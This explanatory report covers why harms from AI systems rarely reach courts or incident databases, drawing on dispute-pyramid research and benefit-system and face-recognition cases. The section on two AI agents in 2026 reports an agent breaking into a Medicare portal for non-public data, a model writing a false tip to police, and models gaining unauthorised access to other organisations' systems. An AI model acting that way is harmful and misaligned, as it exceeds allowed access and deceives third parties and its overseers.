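# Why harms from AI systems may go unreported and unlitigated for years

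## The dispute pyramid: how injuries become lawsuits, and how few do

The dispute pyramid shows how many injuries reach each stage on the way to a lawsuit. The base is everyone with a problem, the middle layers are the people who complained, were refused or hired a lawyer, and the tip is the few who sued. Sociologists of law developed it around 1980, mostly from surveys about car accidents, faulty goods, landlords and discrimination. Galanter (1983), in *Reading the Landscape of Disputes*, reviewed the American evidence of the time and found that only a small portion of troubles and injuries become disputes, and only a small portion of those become lawsuits.

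The same chart is relevant to harms from AI systems. Court files and public lists of AI failures are two places where regulators and researchers look for such harms, and both contain only the cases that someone filed or reported. If most harmed people drop out before then, these records can show few cases for years while the harm continues. So it matters how many people drop out, at which step, and why.

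A *cause of action* is a set of facts for which the law lets a person sue. A tenant has one if the landlord keeps the deposit without grounds, but not if the landlord is merely rude. A *tort* is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which a court can make the wrongdoer pay the injured person, such as careless driving that breaks someone's leg. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. An *incident database* is a public catalogue of such events, which its editors build mostly from news reports.

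The AI lawsuits drawing most attention are tort claims that seek to hold AI companies responsible for personal injury, the Denver litigator Liz Och said in Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider*. Those plaintiffs were willing to argue that existing law covers the facts of their cases. With AI it is often unclear whether it does, so some cases may be missing because people who doubt that the law recognises their claim never bring it. The researchers who ran the main survey behind the dispute pyramid put forward an early version of this idea.

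### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the process by which an injury becomes a dispute into three steps. The process starts with an injurious experience, a harm that has happened to someone whether or not they have noticed it. The paper's example is a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where some people have cancer from the radiation and some of them do not know they are ill.

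*Naming* is the step at which a person comes to see an experience as an injury. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that it may be the critical step, though they admit it is hard to study. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation stopped taking for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years.

*Blaming* turns the named injury into a grievance, the belief that a particular party is responsible and owes a remedy. Someone who resents the weather or inflation has no grievance. A sick shipyard worker has one once he blames his employer or the insulation's manufacturer and thinks that something could be done about it, however unlikely that is in practice. *Claiming* means telling that party so and asking for a remedy. If the other side pays, the matter ends. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side refuses, offers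 less than he asked for, or stalls so long that he takes the delay as a refusal.

Most potential cases have dropped out by the time lawyers and courts usually get involved. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most of them drop out at the early steps, when people do not see the experience as an injury, do not blame anyone for it, or complain to friends and family but never to the party they hold responsible.

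*The antecedents of disputes* (Kritzer, 2011), a review of earlier research, describes the same steps as barriers. The *recognition barrier* can keep people from noticing an injury, the *attribution barrier* from identifying who is responsible, and the *confrontation barrier* from approaching that party with a grievance. A job applicant whom a screening model wrongly ranks low faces all three. She sees only a rejection, which looks like any other. To blame anyone, she would have to learn that software did the ranking, then work out whether the employer or the vendor was at fault. To make a claim, she would have to write to a company that never hired her. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out that some AI injuries can be demonstrated statistically only at the group level, so her own case may not contain the evidence.

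The steps don't always happen in the order the pyramid suggests. Kritzer notes that a lawyer can enter at any point once a person has noticed an injury, and that some people settle on whom to blame only after they have decided to seek compensation. American patients who suspect medical negligence often have to file a claim to get the information they need to determine whether anyone was at fault. Something similar seems likely wherever the defendant holds the records, as the operator of an AI system usually does.

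### Miller and Sarat's survey

The numbers most often attached to the pyramid come from *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981). In January 1980, interviewers telephoned randomly chosen households in five federal court districts (central California, New Mexico, South Carolina, eastern Pennsylvania and eastern Wisconsin), aiming for about 1,000 in each. They reached 5,147 households and asked one person in each whether anyone there had experienced any of 33 types of problem in the past three years. The survey went back only three years because a pretest had shown that recall starts to fail at about that point.

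To count, a problem had to involve roughly $1,000 or more. If it had no obvious dollar value, as with child custody or housing discrimination, the researchers judged whether it was serious enough to include. Miller and Sarat then sorted the problems into broad types. "Tort" covered car accidents, work injuries, and other injury or property damage. "Discrimination" covered employment, schooling and housing, plus a question about any other discrimination.

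About 42% of households reported at least one grievance. For grievances that were over, because the parties had agreed or because nobody was doing anything more about them, the interviewer asked whether the household had sought redress from the other party and what came of it. Disputants also said whether they had used a lawyer and whether the matter had gone to court. Scaled to 1,000 grievances, the answers give these pyramids:

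| Per 1,000 grievances | Claims | Disputes | Lawyers | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 718 | 449 | 103 | 50 |
| Torts | 857 | 201 | 116 | 38 |
| Discrimination | 294 | 216 | 29 | 8 |

Tort victims nearly always make a claim, and the other side contests fewer than a quarter of those claims. Miller and Sarat attribute this to insurance companies, which routinely settle accident claims under well-established rules. By contrast, seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance make no claim, and most of those who do meet resistance. Problems after a divorce often reach court, with 451 filings per 1,000 grievances, because changes to alimony or visiting arrangements often need a judge. UMass Amherst's more recent *Who Files Discrimination Charges* also points to few discrimination filings, citing work suggesting that under 1% of people who experience discrimination file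 a charge, a formal complaint to an enforcement agency.

Each layer of a pyramid is the layer below it multiplied by a *pass rate*, the share of cases at one stage that go on to the next. Written out from the beginning:

filings = injuries × share noticed × share blamed on someone × share claimed × share disputed × share filed

The last three rates come from the survey and are 71.8%, 62.6% and 11.2% for all problems together, so 1,000 grievances × 0.718 × 0.626 × 0.112 gives about 50 filings, as in the table. The chain has no step for hiring a lawyer because Miller and Sarat measured filings as a share of all disputes, whether or not the disputant had a lawyer.

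Discrimination grievances led to fewer lawsuits than tort grievances, 8 against 38 per 1,000, because fewer of the disputes went to court. Only 3.9% of discrimination disputes did, compared with 18.7% of tort disputes. People with discrimination grievances also made claims about a third as often as tort victims, but the other side resisted their claims three times as often. These two differences nearly cancelled out, leaving 216 disputes per 1,000 discrimination grievances and 201 per 1,000 tort grievances. A low rate at one stage need not explain a gap in lawsuits, because the rates multiply and a high rate at another stage can offset it.

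If discrimination grievants had made claims as often as tort victims, with nothing else changed, there would have been about 25 court filings per 1,000 grievances. If they had instead taken their disputes to court as often as tort victims, with their claim rate unchanged, there would have been about 40. Neither figure is a forecast, since the extra claims and suits would probably have been weaker. The 3.9% rate of suing is also imprecise, because it rests on about five lawsuits among 128 disputes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1% to 9%. Even so, any explanation of why so few discrimination grievances become lawsuits has to account for both the decision to claim and the decision to sue.

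### Why few filings do not prove underclaiming

*Underclaiming* means that people with a valid claim do not make it. The survey's rate of 50 lawsuits per 1,000 grievances is not proof of underclaiming, or that the system failed the other 950 people, because 68% of those who claimed got some or all of what they asked for.

Of every 1,000 grievances, about 270 ended in an agreement without difficulty and about 220 in an agreement after some resistance. In the remaining 510 or so, people got nothing from the other party. About 280 never asked, and about 230 asked without success. Any missing lawsuits were mostly in this group, though some of these people had no case. Miller and Sarat did not measure the merit of grievances, and they say they cannot tell how many a court would have upheld.

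The law also affects disputes that never become lawsuits. People press, settle or drop claims partly according to what they think a court would do, as Miller and Sarat point out. Their expectations depend on what courts have done before. A low filing rate for car accidents, where people roughly know how a court would rule, therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a low filing rate where no court has ruled. Kritzer complains that policy debates often treat the rate at which people sue as if it were the rate at which they make claims.

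One of the researchers later found an error in the published outcome figures. Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, reported that a programming mistake had swapped full and partial recovery for the 467 tort claims. The correction raises the share of tort claimants who got everything they asked for from 11.9% to 85.4%, and the share for all claims from 33.8% to 54.8%. The share who got at least something stays at 68%, and the pyramids don't change because they don't depend on how much people recovered.

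The correction does change some of the original paper's conclusions. The paper had reported that claimants who fought for an agreement did better than those who got one easily, and that having a lawyer helped. After the correction, almost nine in ten of those who settled without a dispute recovered in full, against seven in ten of those who had to fight, and having a lawyer made no significant difference across all claims. For torts alone, claimants with lawyers did slightly worse. Miller suspects that lawyers get the harder cases, which is plausible when three-quarters of tort claims never become disputes. The correction also makes it clearer that few people sue after accidents largely because most of them have already been paid.

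### The type of problem matters more than the type of person

Miller and Sarat found that the type of problem and opponent added much more to predictions of who would claim than income and education, which they had expected to be decisive. A model with income, education, age, sex and ethnicity reduced prediction error by 1.9%. Adding experience with lawyers and earlier disputes raised the reduction to 2.5%. Adding the type of problem and whether the opponent was an organisation raised it to 24%.

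All else equal, a household earning over $30,000 was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a claim than one earning under $10,000. But having a discrimination grievance instead of a tort grievance lowered the chance by about 62 points.

Later surveys in other countries found much the same. Kritzer reviews work from England, Canada and Australia in which problem type is the strongest predictor. He also compares claiming rates in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and finds that they are similar within a given type of problem, with some exceptions. The Japanese result is the most surprising, since some earlier scholars had argued that a norm of harmony kept people there from making claims. *Is There the Japanese Way of Dispute Resolution?* (2011) tested this against a national survey from 2005 and found that accident victims in Japan claim and end up in disputes about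 as often as Americans.

Personal circumstances and nationality sometimes affect whether people pursue a grievance. In rural China, families with strong political connections were more likely to do so. Kritzer found that injured people in England and the United States differed little in how often they claimed when they clearly blamed someone else or clearly did not, but among those unsure whether anyone else was to blame, Americans were much more likely to claim. Kritzer thinks this may be cultural but allows that the English rule of the time, under which a losing claimant could owe the other side's legal costs, might also explain it. The finding is relevant to AI systems because many of the people they injure will be unsure whether anyone else is to blame.

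Estimates of how many cases go missing should therefore probably treat different kinds of AI harm separately. A crash involving driver-assistance software belongs with car accidents, where insurers and settled rules already exist. A loan refused by a scoring model looks more like discrimination, and may lead to lawsuits about as often as other discrimination does. An average of the two rates would be inaccurate for both kinds of harm.

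Different types of problem also differ in whether insurance exists, how clear the rules are, whether the parties have to keep dealing with each other, and how lawyers get paid. These factors vary together. The surveys show that they matter as a group but provide much less evidence about which of them matter individually, which Kritzer lists as the obvious next question.

### The explanation from unsettled law

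Miller and Sarat suggested that many people who experienced discrimination were unsure whether their grievance made a sustainable claim, because the rights were fairly new and both the law and popular expectations seemed unsettled. Claiming was routine after car accidents, where the legal principles were old and fairly settled and people knew to call their insurance agent.

Miller and Sarat did not test this explanation. The survey had no questions about what grievants believed about the law, and the statistical models had no variable for how settled the law was. Miller and Sarat also gave several rival explanations, including remedies that were hard to use and fear of being branded a troublemaker. All of these would lower the rate of claiming for discrimination and leave it high for torts, so comparing the two rates cannot show which explanation is right.

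The design also limits the test because interviewers worked from a fixed list of problems. The project aimed to find disputes for which a legal remedy already existed. The legal scholar Raymond Marks had criticised such lists for leaving out problems that the law might recognise only later. Miller and Sarat called the criticism important but kept the list, which suited their purpose. The survey can therefore compare areas where the law is more or less clear, but it has no data on harms for which no cause of action existed, and some harms from AI systems may be of that kind.

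The gap to be explained is also smaller than first reported. Kritzer, Vidmar and Bogart (1991), in *To Confront or Not to Confront*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the survey had defined a claim more strictly for discrimination than for other problems. Any complaint about a faulty purchase counted as a claim, but a complaint to the other party about discrimination counted only if the grievant had also asked for something specific. When they counted complaints alone, the rate for discrimination rose from the published 29% to 57%, still well below the next lowest type, property problems, at 80%.

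Kritzer and colleagues concluded that earlier explanations of the gap were "probably overdrawn". They also found that complaint rates varied widely between types of discrimination. In the American data, 72% of people with a grievance about discrimination in education complained, compared with 63% for jobs and 31% for housing. Rights in all three areas were fairly new, so newness alone does not readily explain the differences. Kritzer and colleagues think ease of leaving is a better candidate, since a rejected tenant can look for another flat more easily than a pupil can change schools, but they had no data to test that either.

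The correction does not change the upper part of the discrimination pyramid. The rates for disputes and filings are based only on the grievants whom Miller and Sarat had counted as claimants, so they cannot simply be multiplied by 57%. The correction also does not change the low rate at which people already in a dispute went to court. If doubt about the law keeps discrimination cases out of court, it may do so mainly at that later stage, where a lawyer's opinion of the claim also matters.

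### Injuries that never became grievances

Every number in the table starts from a grievance, meaning that someone in the household had already noticed a problem and, for nearly all the types listed, already held another party responsible. Miller and Sarat could not separate these two steps because they asked people to look back over three years. A person with an injury they had not noticed would have answered no and ended up among the 58% of households with nothing to report. Miller and Sarat wrote that either most dealings go well or people are reluctant to perceive or acknowledge trouble, and they could not determine which from their data.

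Galanter, and Felstiner and colleagues, say that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, while in the survey 449 of every 1,000 grievances did. The survey's rate seems higher because it counts from grievances rather than injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all injured people notice the injury and half of those blame someone. Then 1,000 injuries yield 250 grievances and, at the survey's rates, about 13 lawsuits, compared with 50 from 1,000 grievances. A survey that starts from grievances would find the same rates however many injuries never became grievances.

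It is hard to measure how often people miss the first steps toward a dispute, because asking about their symptoms can itself make them notice an illness. Felstiner and colleagues suggest comparing the expected rate of injury with the share of people who know they are injured. Suppose a given dose of radiation causes cancer in 30% of the people exposed, but only 10% of an exposed group know they are ill. Two-thirds of the victims have then not named their injury, and researchers can study what distinguishes the other third, such as years of schooling, without identifying the unaware victims individually. But the 30% figure must come from a source other than the victims' own reports.

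## Noticing the harm and tracing it to an AI system

People harmed by an AI system often have only a refusal letter, a bill or a night in a cell as evidence, and people get all of those for ordinary reasons too. To form a grievance, they have to see that the outcome was wrong and connect it to whoever made or used the software. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists these two steps, detection and attribution, as the first of six hurdles between a harm and its appearance in a public database. It places slow, subtle and diffuse harms among the least likely to be recorded.

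### Harms that people cannot see

People seem to recognise AI harms mostly when they appear on a screen. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). About two-thirds said they had come across an AI-related harm at least a few times, most often false information, financial scams and deepfakes. Fewer than one in five had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in awareness in the United States in 2025, when 79% of the AI experts it surveyed thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of the public thought they did so themselves.

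The two-thirds figure probably overstates injuries, since someone can come across a deepfake without being harmed by it. Like Miller and Sarat's survey, it also leaves out people who have not noticed their injury.

Some harms are invisible to each victim even if she knows that software made the decision. Suppose an employer's screening model passes 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. If 1,000 women apply, the model rejects 840, and 40 of those would have passed at the men's rate. So there is about a 5% chance that the disparity is why a given rejected woman missed an interview, and nothing in her own file shows whether it is.

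Someone with the employer's records could compare the two groups, but would need a lot of applicants. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.04² ≈ 1,440.

If the model passed only 10% of women, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the disparity. Small disparities are therefore the hardest to find, even when they affect many people.

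Other harms build up too gradually for any one event to stand out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, including the case of a fourteen-year-old who talked to a Character.AI companion chatbot for months before his death by suicide. The paper points out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A parent who read one exchange might well have found nothing alarming.

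### Blaming oneself, a clerk or the algorithm

People who notice a harm may still blame the wrong cause. Someone told to repay an old benefit may suspect their own paperwork, and someone refused a loan may think a bank clerk made the decision. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that companies can encourage users to blame themselves. Their examples include the warning under ChatGPT's answers that it can make mistakes, which leaves the checking to the user, and companion apps' reminders that users are not talking to a person. Their opinion piece gives no evidence of how many users accept the blame. The warnings may also do some good, as the piece partly concedes.

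People may also blame the AI system instead of the institution behind it, which hinders claims because an algorithm cannot pay compensation. Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that opaque systems that seem to act on their own attract blame that would otherwise fall on those institutions.

In a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, families of deceased patients allege that a model called nH Predict led the company to deny care that doctors had approved. They say UnitedHealth knew that 90% of the denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the model only as a guide. A family could hardly have told from a denial letter which account was true.

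Several firms may also share responsibility, as when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product on the public. Killoran and Park think responsibility can still be clear in such cases. Investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause, yet they can assign responsibility to the people who made particular decisions about design and use. But those investigators can demand documents, which an injured person usually can't do before suing.

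Even researchers who study such cases closely disagree about what went wrong. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded each incident by the one failure most directly implicated. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the usual convention, that supports only tentative conclusions. They disagreed most often over whether a case was deliberate misuse or improper use, and whether an organisation had broken a rule or only a norm.

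In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. One study classified this as a failure of the software's reliability, but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before officers responded. The student could reasonably blame the vendor, the school or the police.

When the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating websites, files and other software, tracing the harm depends even more on records the victim lacks. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an investigator would need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. A log might show, for example, that the agent followed malicious instructions hidden in an email, whose author would then bear some of the blame. Developers and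 deployers hold most of this material, and public incident reports usually leave it out.

Even after journalists or volunteers have publicly connected an incident to an AI system, there is often no recorded attempt to work out who was responsible. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues used a language model to code the responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies. In 47% of them, someone took a step toward establishing responsibility, such as an investigation or audit. There was some form of remedy in 25%, and 6% mentioned compensation. The model's coding of actions matched human coders 87% of the time, and news reports miss private settlements, so the true shares may be somewhat different.

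### Benefits systems and face recognition

The dates of both the harm and its discovery are known for three benefits scandals and a series of wrongful arrests. Two of the systems used simple automated rules, and two used machine learning, in which software derives rules from data.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. MiDAS had no machine learning. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, among other checks, spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. A person who worked for six weeks and claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned wages while claiming. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work, and a missing reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The agency charged penalties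 of up to four times the benefits, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

For almost two years, MiDAS issued many of these findings without any human check. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Some people first learned they had been accused when their tax refunds disappeared. A federal lawsuit in April 2015 brought the problem into public view, and the agency stopped the fully automated findings that year. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another case.

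Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also used a simple rule, made nearly the same mistake. In pilots from 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from the tax office. If the figures differed and the person could not prove what they had earned, it spread the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would be treated as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and was entitled to support. The government would then demand some of that support back, and it was up to her to find payslips from years earlier.

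Recipients knew about these debts as soon as the letters came, but could not easily tell whether the error was their own. That began to change around the end of 2016, when the press reported many similar cases and volunteers started collecting people's accounts on a website called Not My Debt. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from the ruling. In November 2019 the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds.

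In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded large repayments over minor errors. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was wrong, and officials reviewed the high-scoring applications. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But much of the damage had other causes. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies, treating every customer as a suspect, and they read the law as requiring parents to repay the full benefit for a small mistake, so a parent who blamed the officials would have been at least partly right.

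The lawyer Eva González Pérez was one of the first to see a pattern, because her husband ran a childcare agency and many of its customers had lost their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of these families in 2017, and newspapers and television began covering the story in 2018. The role of the risk model and nationality became clear only later, largely through a 2020 report by the Dutch data-protection authority. In December 2020 the government announced €30,000 in compensation for each affected parent, and in January 2021 it resigned.

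Face-recognition software, which also uses machine learning, compares a face in an image with a large set of photographs and returns the closest matches, whether or not the right person is among them. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shop theft he had not committed and held him for about 30 hours. He found out why because a detective saw that he did not look like the man in the security footage and said the computer must have got it wrong. The *New York Times* reported the case that June. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone.

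Other suspects may never hear such a remark. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2024 that police in many American departments routinely did not tell defendants that face recognition had led officers to them. Arrest reports said that officers had identified the suspect through "investigative means". Someone arrested this way would probably blame a mistaken witness or a careless officer.

| Case | Type of system | First harm | Public recognition | Remedy |
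|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Simple rules | October 2013 | April 2015 | Refunds from 2017, settlement in 2022 |
| Robodebt, Australia | Simple rules | 2015 | December 2016 to January 2017 | Refunds from 2020, further settlement in 2025 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Machine learning, with human investigations | By 2014 | 2017 to 2018 | Compensation from December 2020 |
| Arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit | Machine learning | January 2020 | June 2020 | June 2024 |

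In most of these cases, victims waited longer for a remedy after the harm was publicly recognized than they had waited for that recognition. Delay in noticing therefore explains only part of their wait, and the rest has more to do with government resistance and the courts. The table can't show the typical delay, though, because it omits harms that were never traced to a system and made public.

Harms from machine learning don't clearly take longer to recognize. Averaging income is simple enough to explain in a paragraph, yet both schemes that relied on it took about a year and a half to become public controversies. The Williams case surfaced within months because an officer talked. Four cases are far too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that whether anyone tells the victim how the decision was made matters more than how complicated the software is.

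### Two AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in company tests acted on government websites in Australia and the United States. In both cases, the bodies that ran the sites learned of it from the AI developer almost three months later.

Most of the dates for the first case come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

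OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

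The email came 83 days after the breach and about a month after OpenAI had identified the incident. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. OpenAI's review also found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI apologised for the incident and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

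The second agent was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test on 18 July, it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The test instructions ruled out logging in and entering personal data, but not sending forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

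After Anthropic called, police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department said that staff vet every tip before anyone follows it up, and that a tip only gives investigators a lead to assess. These safeguards seem to have worked here, but the text looked like an ordinary message from a member of the public. If detectives had questioned someone because of it, neither they nor that person would have had any obvious way to learn that software had written it.

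Developers can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. That set contained the fourth incident, from January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

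That search supports relying on developers, since no outside body could have made it. But it covers only what the company can see. There may be no comparable records when a customer runs an agent with its own tools or an open model on its own computers. Telling a website's operator also does not inform the public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company notified every government agency involved in the cases it covers, but withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. If any of those cases had affected someone else, that person would have had to learn of it from the agency.

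### Duties to tell people that software was involved

When people can't discover that a decision was automated, the obvious remedy is to require organisations to tell them, and European law goes furthest in this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that makes a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects must tell the person affected that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

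The word "purely" leaves a large gap, because an organisation can say that an employee made the final decision. UnitedHealth makes a similar argument in the American lawsuit. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the result. In February 2025 it added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

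The EU's AI Act covers decisions in which software only assists. Organisations that use high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, must tell people when they use one to make or help make decisions about them. Those people can also ask what part the system played. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU institutions have since moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027. The right to an explanation applies only when people ask for one, so it is of little use to those who don't suspect that there is anything to explain.

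The United States has no general duty of this kind. A lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, but doesn't have to mention that a model produced them. States have added rules of their own:

- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal.
- California's privacy regulations will require many businesses, from January 2027, to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people.
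- Colorado passed a broad duty covering high-risk systems in 2024, and its legislators then postponed it before it took effect.

New York City has the longest record, and it isn't encouraging. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law that requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias, publish the results and notify candidates. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers' websites and found audit results on 18 and notices on 13. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement and employers make that decision themselves. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years, but candidates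 who never saw a notice would have had little reason to complain.

People may also not read the notices they receive. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% failed to notice a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. People probably pay more attention to a letter refusing them a job than to terms they must click through before signing up. This is a reason to send notices with the decision and to include the name of the software and a contact, although there is little direct evidence on whether such notices lead people to complain. The notices MiDAS sent failed partly because they went to accounts that people no longer opened.

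### What late recognition costs

A *limitation period* is the time a person has to sue. For a personal injury it is two or three years in most American states. American workers and job applicants who suspect discrimination must usually act much sooner, by filing a charge with a federal agency within 180 days, or 300 days in states with their own enforcement agency. The 81 days between the false Philadelphia tip and the notice to police would have used up almost half of a 180-day deadline.

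When the limitations period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Under the older rule, it starts at the injury, so a person can lose a claim before learning they have one. Under the *discovery rule*, it starts when the person knew, or reasonably should have known, certain facts, but courts and legislatures differ on which facts count.

In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the time limit for a claim started once the claimant knew of the injury and its cause. William Kubrick had lost some of his hearing after a veterans' hospital treated an infection with the antibiotic neomycin in 1968. He learned in January 1969 that the drug had probably caused the loss, but only in 1971 that the doctors might have been careless, and he made his claim in 1972. The court ruled that the two years allowed had run from 1969, before he had a grievance in the dispute pyramid's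 sense.

Filing deadlines could be harsh on people harmed by AI systems. American courts generally start the clock when an applicant learns she was rejected, even if she doesn't yet know that the rejection might have been discriminatory. It is less clear whether someone knows the cause of the harm if she knows that the bank refused her loan but not that a model scored her application. Judges can sometimes extend a deadline when the defendant concealed the facts, but an employer that never mentions its software may not have concealed anything in the legal sense.

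The MiDAS litigation depended on a similar question. Michigan gives people six months to notify the state that they intend to sue it over property damage. An appeals court counted from the notices of fraud and threw out the claims as too late. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court counted instead from when the agency first took each person's money, which saved the claims of two of the three named plaintiffs. The third plaintiff was still too late because the agency had started garnishing that person's wages earlier. Under the appeals court's reading, people would have lost their claims because of notices that some of them had never seen.

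Even a generous discovery rule usually has an outer limit, known in American law as a *statute of repose*, which applies whether or not the person could have known about the harm. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person has two years to sue after discovering a violation, but no more than five years after the violation itself. Defendants have a reasonable case for such limits, since witnesses forget and firms delete records. Evidence about AI systems may be lost quickly, because developers replace models often and may not keep the version that made a particular decision.

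The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, is more favourable to people who find out late. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has three years to bring a claim, starting when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the party responsible. Claims are cut off ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. But the directive covers only death, injury and damage to property or data, so it does not apply to an unfair refusal of a job or a loan.

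A simple calculation shows how much time limits on lawsuits can matter. Suppose that half of victims recognise what happened within three years, half of the remainder within the next three, and so on, and that everyone sues as soon as they know. If the limit is two years from the injury, about 63% of victims will recognise the harm too late. With a discovery rule and a final cut-off ten years after the injury, the share falls to about 10%. The three-year figure is invented, and real victims don't all sue, but under either rule the people with the slowest and least visible injuries lose their claims first.

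## How often injured people claim, and why many do not

Filing deadlines stop only people who would otherwise have sued. Many injured people never make a claim, and surveys miss those who have not noticed their injury. The best counts come from hospital files, which record what happened to each patient whether or not the patient complained.

### Counting injuries from hospital files

In a *record review*, doctors read a random sample of hospital files. They decide which patients were injured by their treatment, and which of those injuries came from negligence, meaning care below the standard of an average practitioner. Researchers then look for the same patients in a register of malpractice claims. Nobody interviews the patients, so the count of injured people can include some who never suspected anything had gone wrong.

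The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed patient files from New York hospitals for 1984. Nurses and records staff screened 30,195 files for any of 18 warning signs and passed 7,817 to physicians. Two physicians judged each case independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. The physicians counted an injury only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled afterwards.

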